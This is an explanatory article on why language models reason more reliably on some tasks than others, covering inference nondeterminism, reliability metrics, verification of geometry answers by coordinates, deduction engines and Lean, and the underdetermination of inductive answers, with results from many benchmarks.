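# Why language models reason more reliably on some tasks than others, and why open-ended inductive and causal answers are hard to verify

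## What do reliable, stable and checkable mean for a model's reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and solve problems. People now use these models for tasks that require reasoning, such as solving an equation or finding out why a machine stopped. The reliability of the answers varies considerably from task to task, and so does the difficulty of checking them. Being reliable and being easy to check are different properties, and a few definitions help to distinguish them.

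### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model computes each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. Users do not always see these steps. Newer Claude models leave them out of the reply by default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

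Two runs can differ because the software chooses each token partly at random. If a token has a probability of 30%, the software will choose it about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same question should give the same text every time.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same request, even at temperature 0. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, for which its engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model from Alibaba. At temperature 0, they got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

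The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which depends on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the later text builds on that choice. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, they got 1,000 identical texts, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

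Near-ties are common in models that write long chains of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Even without random picking, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9% across twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues also found in *ReasonBENCH* (2025) that results still vary between runs at temperature 0. Users of the newest Claude models can no longer set the temperature, and Anthropic says that a setting of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the earlier ones.

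### Right, stable, checkable

The two Feynman texts differ but don't contradict each other, because Queens is part of New York City. Usually only a change in the answer matters, so stability here means how little the answer changes over repeated runs or rewordings of the question, whether or not it is correct. Reliability is how consistently a model gives correct answers over repeated runs and close variants of a question. A task is checkable, or verifiable, if an agreed procedure can tell a correct answer from a wrong one with acceptable effort. The verifier is whatever does the checking, which may be a program, a person or another model.

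Suppose someone puts four questions to a model, twenty times each.

- Two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°; what is the third? The model replies 70° every time. It is stable and right.
- How many times does the letter r occur in "strawberry"? The model replies "two" every time. It is stable and wrong, and no amount of asking again will expose the error.
- On what day of the week did 1 March 1900 fall? The model replies Thursday fourteen times and Friday six times. Thursday is correct, and Friday is what comes of treating 1900 as a leap year. The model is unstable, and a user who asks once has no way of telling which kind of run they got.
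- Why did a certain café lose a third of its customers in March? The model replies every time that roadworks kept people off the street. Suppose that this is true. The owner still cannot run March again without the roadworks, so the answer is right and nobody can confirm it.

Comparing the runs with one another is enough to measure stability, but measuring reliability also requires a verifier. For the café, agreement between runs is therefore the only figure that is easy to get. That agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake in every run, as the strawberry question shows.

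Verifiers differ in how thorough they are. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding an order. Their verifier is mainly a program that compares the final state of the company's database with the state the task requires. In 67% of the failed attempts they analysed, the model had finished cleanly, changed something in the records and received no error message at its last step. Someone who read only the closing message, or glanced at the log, could easily have judged these attempts successful.

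Researchers use these terms differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, to include whether a system's stated confidence matches its results and how much harm its failures do. Its term "consistency" is close to stability. If a model succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the model always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses "consistency" for repeated runs and "robustness" for paraphrases and changes of format. Stability, as defined above, covers both.

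### Three models that are right 90% of the time

Most published test scores are accuracies, meaning the share of answers that are correct, with one try per question or an average over several. Two other measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k, the chance that all k are. Pass@k describes what a user can get with a good verifier at hand. Programmers used it first, because unit tests (small programs that check code) can pick out the one working attempt, so the failed attempts matter little. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k for work where every attempt reaches a customer. It describes what a user can count on without a good verifier.

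If a model has probability p of getting a question right and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The score for a test is the average over its questions. For example, three models could each be right 90% of the time.

| How the errors fall | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random: every question has a 90% chance | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Mixed: half the questions always right, half right 80% of the time | 90% | 99.9% | 70% |
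| Fixed: the same tenth of the questions always wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 66% is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. The model in the last row passes all four runs on nine questions in ten and fails all four on the tenth, so its pass^4 is 90%. An accuracy of 90% is compatible with any pass^4 between 66% and 90%, because averaging ignores which questions the successes came from. Rabanser and colleagues likewise object that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random.

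If a model's errors occur at random, taking a majority vote over three runs raises its accuracy from 90% to about 97%. Voting doesn't help if the model gets the same questions wrong every time, but a user can learn which questions to avoid asking it.

Real models differ in this way. Li and colleagues gave each model twenty attempts at every task. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, succeeded in 58.31% of attempts and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 57.37%. But GPT-6 Astra solved 46.89% of the tasks on all twenty attempts (its pass^20 score), while Kimi-K3 solved 17.60%.

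| Result over 20 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 231 tasks | 68 tasks |
| Failed every time | 147 tasks | 31 tasks |
| Sometimes passed, sometimes failed | 129 tasks | 408 tasks |

GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict every time on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on a fifth. But Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once (476 against 360), so it would be the better choice of the two if there were a dependable verifier and time for retries.

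These measures are estimates, and they are rough when based on only a few runs. The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k observed runs that contain no failure. If five of six runs are correct, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33% although the accuracy is 83%. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, success in every observed run does not establish that the true chance of success is exactly one. A model with a 95% chance of passing a task will pass it twenty times in a row more than a third of the time. Runs are also not always independent, and according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), deviations from the simple p^k formula are common.

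Measuring reliability requires testing a model on close variants of a question as well as on repeated runs. Some tests now do both. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a model full credit only if it answers four versions of an easy question correctly on every run.

### Kinds of inference and forms of answer

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if all tickets sold before noon are half price and this ticket was sold at 10 a.m., then it was half price.

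Induction means inferring a general rule from particular cases. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) gives the example of someone who knows three cute cats, Sally, Polly and Amy, and concludes that all cats are cute. A fourth cat that isn't cute would disprove the rule.

Abduction is inference to the best explanation. For example, someone who hears birdsong concludes that there is a bird outside. Sun and Saparov note that someone playing a recording would also explain the sound, but is less likely.

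A causal explanation is an account of what produced an outcome, and it implies what would have happened otherwise. "The kitchen lights went out because the kettle tripped the fuse" implies that the lights would have stayed on without the kettle. People often reach causal explanations by abduction, but abduction need not concern causes, as when someone concludes from an animal's stripes that it is a tiger. Chang and Chang (2026) observe in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording and auditing machine reasoning, that a single causal claim may need deduction, induction and abduction, as well as a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

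A task's answer can be constrained or open-ended, whatever kind of inference the task requires. A constrained answer has a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. An open-ended answer is free text, and often more than one answer is acceptable.

| | Constrained answer | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°. What is the third? | Prove that the angles of any triangle add up to 180°. |
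| Induction, abduction or causal explanation | What number comes next: 2, 4, 8, 16? | Why did the café lose a third of its customers in March? |

The split between checkable and uncheckable answers does not follow the table's columns or its rows. The proof is free text, and there are many correct ways to write it. If the model writes it in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program can check every step. If the model writes it in ordinary prose, it has to be read by a person or by a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers.

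An inductive question can have a single marked answer. Sun and Saparov invented small fictional worlds, hid one or more of the facts that held in them, and asked models to recover the hidden facts from a set of observations. They counted an answer as strongly correct if it matched the hidden facts exactly, and as weakly correct if it only accounted for all the observations. Their answer key is sound because they built the worlds themselves. The question about the café's March has no such key, because nobody designed the events it asks about. An examiner could turn it into a choice between four causes, which would be quick to mark, but whoever wrote the key would first have to work out which cause was the right one.

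Answer format also affects measured stability. Two random guesses among four options agree a quarter of the time, while random free-text answers almost never match. Some of the stability of multiple-choice results may therefore come from the format alone.

A geometry problem with a numerical answer differs from an open question about causes in both the kind of inference and the form of the answer, so a gap between a model's scores on the two could come from either difference. To separate their effects, a study has to hold one fixed by comparing tasks within a single row or column of the table.

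## Why can a geometry answer be checked, and what does the check miss?

If two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°, the third must be 70°. We can know this without measuring the triangle because it follows from those two angles and the axioms of Euclidean geometry, a short list of assumptions about points, lines and distances.

The check works only if the problem states everything that matters. Suppose a triangle has sides of 13 and 14 and an area of 84, and someone asks for the third side. If the side of 14 runs from (0,0) to (14,0), an area of 84 requires a height of 12. A corner at height 12 and at distance 13 from (0,0) can lie at (5,12) or (−5,12), so the third side is either 15 or √505, which is about 22.5. Both answers are correct, but a short calculation finds them and shows that knowing whether the triangle has an obtuse angle would decide between them.

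### How much of geometry a machine can decide

A mechanical procedure can check any statement in a large part of geometry. The logician Alfred Tarski proved this around 1930 and published the full proof in 1948. His "elementary" geometry contains statements built from points, two relations (one point lies between two others; two points are as far apart as another two) and the logical words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". Tarski showed that this theory is complete, meaning that the axioms either prove or refute each such statement, and decidable, meaning that a fixed procedure determines which in a finite number of steps.

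The procedure first replaces points with coordinates, which turns the statement into one about real numbers. Then it removes each "for all" and "there is" in turn. For example, it can replace "there is a number x with x² + bx + c = 0" with the equivalent condition that b² − 4c is not negative, which doesn't involve x. Once every "for all" and "there is" has been removed, only arithmetic is left.

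Tarski's theorem doesn't cover statements about all whole numbers, such as claims about polygons with any number of sides, or statements about arbitrary sets of points. Much research in geometry involves such statements. For example, Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). Tarski's procedure could in principle find the largest number of pairs for any one value of n. But the conjecture concerns all values of n at once, so the disproof needed an argument outside elementary geometry.

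Although a general procedure can decide these problems, its running time grows so fast with the number of points that it is useless for many ordinary ones. *Hilbert-Geo* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the algebraic methods that early geometry programs used instead or as improvements, including Wu's method, Gröbner bases and cylindrical algebraic decomposition. All of them turn a figure into equations.

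### Checking the number

The simplest check is to put numbers into the figure. Suppose a model has to find the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. Heron's formula uses half the perimeter, here 21, and gives √(21 × 8 × 7 × 6) = √7056 = 84. Placing the corners at (0,0), (14,0) and (5,12) gives a base of 14 and a height of 12, so the area is ½ × 14 × 12 = 84. The two calculations have little in common, so their agreement is good evidence that 84 is right.

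Now suppose the model uses the rule that a triangle's area is always twice its perimeter. The perimeter is 42, so the model answers 84 and passes the same check.

| Sides | True area | Twice the perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| 13, 14, 15 | 84 | 84 |
| 12, 16, 20 | 96 | 96 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 24 |
| 26, 28, 30 | 336 | 168 |

The area of any triangle is half its perimeter times the radius of the largest circle that fits inside it. The false rule therefore works exactly when that radius is 4, as it is in the first two rows. Someone who tested the model on only those two triangles would find both answers correct. A single test on the 3-4-5 triangle would show that the rule is false.

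Coordinates can also test a general statement, such as "the height of a triangle meets the base at its midpoint". This is true for the triangle (0,0), (4,0), (2,3), but that triangle is a poor test because two of its sides are equal. For (0,0), (14,0), (5,12), the height meets the base at x = 5 and the midpoint is at x = 7, so the statement is false. If a claim reduces to a polynomial equation in freely chosen coordinates, a false claim fails for almost every choice, so a claim that passes on a few random triangles, checked with exact arithmetic, has very strong evidence behind it. The check still doesn't prove the claim or explain why it holds.

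### Checking the steps with a deduction engine

A symbolic deduction engine is a program that derives new facts from old ones by fixed rules. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, combined such an engine with a language model. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, describes the two as taking turns. The textbook proof that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C shows how this works:

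1. Someone writes the problem in a formal language that the engine can process.
2. The engine applies its rules to the given facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until nothing new appears.
3. If the goal is still missing, the language model proposes an extra point, for example the midpoint M of BC. The engine cannot add points itself.
4. The engine runs again. The triangles ABM and ACM now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and their angles at B and C are equal.

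The language model is the unreliable part of the system, but it only suggests where to look. Every step of the finished proof comes from the engine's rules, so a poor suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a proof of a false statement.

Later work suggests that the proposals don't have to be very good. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 24 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school students, while adding points at random solved 25. The paper's own system, HAGeo, chooses points by simple rules of thumb and reaches the level of a gold medallist without a neural network. Its engine is about twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, which helps to make so much guessing practical. Google DeepMind took a different route with AlphaGeometry2, which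 *AI for Mathematics* also places at gold-medal level. Its formal language can express more kinds of problem, such as those about moving points, and its parallel searches share what they find.

General language models have since caught up, and they write their proofs in ordinary prose. At the 2025 olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A system from Huawei did the same, while only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The six olympiad problems usually include at least one in geometry, so geometry of this standard is no longer hard for the best models.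 But a reader still has to check a prose proof, as the olympiad's organisers did when they graded the solutions RedNote submitted.

### Checking the whole proof in Lean

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. A proof that reached 84 using the false rule would fail, because it would have to include a proof of that rule, and none exists.

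This means people don't have to sort through wrong attempts themselves. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a test of AI agents that had to write their proofs in Lean. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems from Erdős's collection, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Lean rejected the faulty proofs, so no mathematician had to read through failed attempts at the other 344 problems to find the nine correct proofs. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and running Lean solved the same nine problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

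Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, the theorem "if three points are at distances 1, 2 and 5 from one another, the triangle they form has an area of 84" assumes points that can't exist, because 1 and 2 add up to less than 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of this theorem, and also a proof that the area is 85. A typing error in one side length can produce such a theorem.

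OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of new results in October 2026, with Lean versions of some of the proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. This is weak evidence that Lean code protects against such errors, because three papers picked at random from the release would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

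Xena describes Lean code as an important signal, but recommends some tests first if an AI wrote it. The obvious test is to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. It also helps to look for extra axioms and for placeholders that let an unproved step stand. The kernel can also have faults. A public account published in August 2026 described a soundness bug in Lean, an error that could let a false proof through. Such faults are much rarer than badly written statements, and running the proof through a second, independent kernel is a good defence against them.

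### Right answers with wrong steps

The false area rule is an invented example. *Milestones over Outcome* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real models get the final answer right but intermediate answers wrong. A formal program generated 256 test problems with verified proofs. The researchers turned each proof step into a question with a numerical answer, called a sub-goal. For example, "AB and CD are equally long" became "what is AB divided by CD?", with the answer 1. Models had to give the value of every sub-goal in order, and the last value was the answer to the original problem.

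| Model | Final answer right | Sub-goals right, on average | Every sub-goal right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 88.7% | 44.5% |
| o4-mini | 84.0% | 88.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.5% | 86.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 42.6% | 44.8% | 31.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right final answer to 212 problems but got at least one earlier value wrong in 98 of them. o4-mini ranks first on final answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first when every value in the chain must be correct. The small Qwen model solves far fewer problems, but it usually gets the whole chain right on those it solves.

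Part of the drop from 82.8% to 44.5% is arithmetic. If each sub-goal has an 88.7% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of seven is entirely right only 43% of the time. The test set also leans towards long chains. A wrong sub-goal doesn't prove that the model reached its final answer by bad reasoning, since it may have taken another route that didn't need that value. So the 98 problems are an upper limit on how often Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a right answer through a step that this test could show to be wrong. The test would miss an error in the reasoning between two correct values. The study does establish that a correct final answer is a poor guide to whether the rest of the solution is correct.

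*GeoBench* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find the bad step themselves. It gave them 147 flawed solutions and asked them to choose the first faulty step from four options. The best score was 27.89%, about three questions better than the 25.71% for random choice. Human experts scored 52.94%. OpenAI's o3 scored only 22.45%, although it was right 91% of the time on another GeoBench task, which asked what had to be true just before the conclusion.

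"Faulty" has an unusual meaning in this test. The program that generated the solutions derives its steps by rule, and the faulty step is the first one that leaves the path to the goal. That step can be a valid deduction that leads somewhere else. The test therefore measures whether models can recognise a detour, and the experts' own difficulty with it suggests that the question isn't very clear. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence that current models can't find an invalid step in a proof.

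### The same problem in another form

Geometry also allows controlled tests of stability, because the same problem can be stated in several equivalent ways. We can ask for the area of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, give the coordinates of its three corners instead, or describe two sides as vectors and ask for half the length of their cross product. The answer is ½ × 5 × 12 = 30 in each case.

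Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, wrote 158 school problems in all three forms and gave them to eleven models. Most models did best on the ordinary Euclidean wording and worst on vectors, and the largest gap was 14 percentage points. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 66.5% of the problems in all three forms, the highest share of any model, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 4.4%.

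The researchers then tried a second prompt on six of the models, asking them to convert a problem to Euclidean form before solving it. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 were typical of the stronger models:

| Prompt | Euclidean | Coordinates | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve directly | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Convert, then solve | 94% | 96% | 96% |

The choice of prompt affected the score much more than the choice between Euclidean and vector geometry. Jawandhia and colleagues conclude that the models could do the geometry but that the vector form made it harder for them to show it. However, the score on the Euclidean form, which needed no conversion, also rose by 34 points when the prompt changed. Something about the first prompt must have held the model back on every form, possibly its strict output format. An answer that broke any formatting rule was counted as wrong, though the researchers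 also reviewed many of the answers by hand.

The results for GPT-5.2 support the same conclusion. With the direct prompt, it gave identical output for all three forms on 81.6% of the problems, but it was right on all three for only 46.2%. It therefore gave the same wrong output three times on at least a third of these school problems, which is odd for such a strong model. The answer key is unlikely to be the cause, since Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it on about 95% of the problems with the other prompt. The researchers didn't try that prompt on GPT-5.2, so it is unclear how much of its failure was due to the geometry.

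Feng and colleagues made a gentler change, rotating their diagrams by up to 20°. The scores of four Qwen models usually moved by less than four points, and never by more than about eight. This is only weak evidence of stability, because an average can stay steady while many individual answers change in opposite directions.

Scores also depend on how answers are marked. *GeoChallenge* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaGeometry's engine to generate problems with four possible conclusions, any number of which could be true. A model had to select exactly the right set, so a random guess had a 6.25% chance of being correct. On a test set of 908 problems, the best model given diagrams, GPT-5-nano, scored 75.89%, while two graduate students averaged 94.74%.

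Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 69.74% of the individual options correctly but got only 24.45% of the problems exactly right. Four independent judgements, each with a 69.74% chance of being right, would all be right 23.7% of the time. Independent errors therefore explain the gap as well as a failure to produce a consistent answer, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret such gaps. The same calculation predicts 53% for GPT-5-nano, well below its actual score. Its mistakes must be concentrated in fewer problems than independent errors would be, which is better for a user who wants complete answers.

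The students' lead also depends on the diagrams. Without diagrams, the students' score fell to 42.86%, while the best model, a Qwen3 model, got 75.55%. The text contained all the necessary facts, so the students had apparently been reading many answers off the picture, and Zhang and colleagues allow for this. They ran each model only once per problem and cut off answers at 16,384 tokens. Some answers reached that limit before a conclusion, so a low score, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 38.60% with diagrams and 51.21% without them, doesn't always mean that the model couldn't solve the problem.

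### Misread diagrams and misstated problems

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15, and a model misreads the 13 in the diagram as 18. The model can then prove in Lean that a triangle with sides of 14, 15 and 18 has an area of about 102. Calculating with coordinates or running a deduction engine will confirm that area, but the correct answer to the original problem is 84. All three checks start from a formal statement of the problem, so they can't detect an error made in producing that statement.

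Such errors are common. Xu and colleagues examined the problems that two models got wrong in a set of 1,908 solid geometry problems. Misread diagrams accounted for 34% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38% of those by GPT-5, about as many as faulty reasoning did. Their own system, Hilbert-Geo, separates reading the problem from reasoning about it. A language model first translates the text and diagram into a formal description, and an engine with 220 theorems then searches for a solution. Hilbert-Geo solved 77.3% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engine solves most solvable problems in little more than a second. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the unsolved problems to a wrong translation or a flaw in the problem, but they also mention searches that grew too large.

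Exam questions rely heavily on diagrams, unlike olympiad problems, which normally come in words alone. *MetaReason* (Yin, Wang et al., 2026) collected 1,000 exam problems in plane geometry and deliberately included many hard ones. GPT-5.2 got 48.7% of them right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 36.0%, although Gemini scored 97.1% on GeoQA, an older and easier set. Both models are older than the ones that earned full marks at the 2026 olympiad, and Gemini's lower score on the new set reflects harder problems as well as harder diagrams. But a perfect olympiad score doesn't show that a model can read a figure, because the olympiad hardly tests this.

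Yin and colleagues also built a check for the translation. One model translates the diagram into a list of points, lines and circles, and a program draws a new diagram from that list. A second model compares the two diagrams and rejects the list if they don't match. Human annotators found that only 52.5% to 82.0% of the translations were correct, depending on the set of problems. The second model caught more than 90% of the bad ones. The remaining errors pass to the next stage, and no later proof checker would find them.

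## Why do examples not settle an inductive question?

Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 8, 16 will say that 32 comes next, but 31 can also follow. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into regions. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16, but six give at most 31. Doubling and counting regions both fit the four numbers, and nothing in the question excludes either.

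A problem about a triangle with sides of 13 and 14 and an area of 84 also has two possible answers, but one more fact is enough to identify the correct one. A fifth number in the sequence would rule out at least one of the two rules, but infinitely many others would still fit. Philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines the answer when several incompatible answers fit all the evidence.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

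The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the basic difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished people in the past, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. This assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that logic can't justify the assumption, because we can imagine, without contradiction, a loaf that looks the same but poisons us. Experience can't justify it either, because its past success is evidence for it only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past. He concluded that such expectations come from habit.

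In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. Even someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past has to say in what respect. His example uses an invented word, "grue". With 1 January 2030 as the cutoff date, a thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second claim implies that any emerald first examined in 2030 will be blue.

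Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word with a date in its definition. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have already used in many predictions, which he called entrenched. If he was right, "green" is the better choice partly because of the history of our language, and examining more emeralds today wouldn't reveal that.

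### Three numbers and three rules

Suppose a hidden rule picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and we know that 8, 16 and 64 fit it. The rule could be "even numbers", "multiples of 4" or "powers of two from 2 to 64". The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum used questions like this in the late 1990s to study how people generalise.

If someone draws the three examples at random from the n numbers that fit the rule, putting each one back before the next draw, the probability of drawing 8, then 16, then 64 is (1/n)³.

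| Rule | Numbers that fit | Probability of these draws | Relative to "even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 1 |
| Multiples of 4 | 25 | 1 in 15,625 | 8 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 in 216 | about 579 |

The three draws are (50/6)³, or about 579, times as likely under the rule "powers of two" as under "even numbers". If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for all three to be powers of two.

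Now suppose that a player who didn't know the rule chose 8, 16 and 64, and a referee said that all three fit. Each of the three rules predicts that reply with certainty, so the data favour none of them. The examples are the same as before, and only how they were chosen has changed. A question that lists just the three numbers leaves this out, so its right answer depends on an unstated assumption about how they were chosen.

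Even knowing that the draws were random isn't enough to settle the question. The rule "8, 16, 64 and nothing else" has only three members and gives these draws a probability of 1 in 27, which beats the powers of two by 8 to 1. A rule that just lists the examples will always win on this measure. To avoid choosing it, we need to judge how plausible each rule is before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then multiplies those prior odds by the odds from the examples. Someone who thought "even numbers" 20 times as likely as "powers of two" before seeing the examples should end up favouring the powers of two by about 29 to 1, because the examples favour them by about 579 to 1 and 579 divided by 20 is about 29.

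Testing 12 would help, because it is even and a multiple of 4 but not a power of two. If 12 fits, the powers-of-two rule is wrong, and if it doesn't, the other two rules are wrong.

### Tests that could prove a rule wrong

In an experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many settled on something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. Each one fitted, because the rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who proposes only triples that fit a hypothesis can never find out that it is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown them the mistake, because it fits the rule but not their hypothesis.

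Psychologists often describe testing only examples that fit a hypothesis as confirmation bias, but Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that such tests are sometimes the right ones. If the hypothesis is "even numbers" and the rule is "powers of two", trying 12 refutes the hypothesis, because 12 is even but not a power of two. Testing examples that don't fit the hypothesis is essential only when the hypothesis is too narrow.

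*FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave twelve language models a version of Wason's task that uses categories, because the original is probably in their training data. In one game, the examples were a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsius glis (a small primate), and the hidden rule was "animal". On each turn, the tested model could propose three more items and state the hypothesis it was testing, and a separate copy of the same model replied whether the items fitted the rule. The tested model could also guess the rule, and a wrong guess didn't end the game, which lasted up to 20 turns.

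GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a chain of thought before answering), won 75% of the 100 games. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without such training, won 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning training. GPT-5-Nano, for example, won only 12%.

Models that mostly tested examples that fit their own hypothesis won less often. Such tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66% and 82% of those by models without reasoning training. In a statistical analysis of all 1,200 games, the odds of winning were about 60 times lower in a game with only such tests than in a game with none. Wrong replies from the second copy made little difference.

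Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that trying to disprove a hypothesis is the main cause of success. But they designed the games so that a player's first hypothesis would usually be too narrow, which favors this strategy. They also observed the models' strategies rather than assigning them, so the models that tested more widely may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

How the examples were chosen matters here too. The researchers drew the bat, the seabird and the primate from the vertebrates, not from all animals. A player that assumed they were random examples of the rule would have good reason to prefer "vertebrate", just as random draws favour the powers of two. That assumption would make its answer wrong, though its reasoning could otherwise be sound.

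In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it tried at least one rule about the words themselves, such as how many vowels they contain. Such a rule can fit every example seen so far, and is wrong in these games only because the designers had categories in mind.

### Finding one rule or finding them all

A model that finds one rule that fits the examples may still miss most of the other rules that fit. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HypoSpace*, using problems for which a program can list every valid answer. In one kind of problem, the model sees stacks of blocks from directly above and proposes a height for each stack. With three stacks of up to three blocks each, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures fit the view. In a second kind, it proposes logical rules that link two parents' traits to a child's, and in a third, causal graphs that fit the same data. The researchers asked the model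 for as many proposals as there were valid answers and included its earlier proposals in each request.

| Task | Model | Proposals that were valid | Valid answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 27 valid answers | GPT-5 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Blocks, 125 valid answers | GPT-5 | 100% | 75.2% |
| Blocks, 125 valid answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 64.8% |
| Logical rules, hardest level | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 48.0% |
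| Logical rules, hardest level | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 14.1% |

On the hardest logical rules, GPT-4o made valid proposals slightly more often than GPT-5 but found less than a third as many of the valid rules, largely because it repeated itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro found barely more structures than random picking would, although it could see what it had already proposed. Picking 125 times at random from 125 structures would find about 63% of them, because each structure has a chance of (1 − 1/125)^125, or about 37%, of never being picked.

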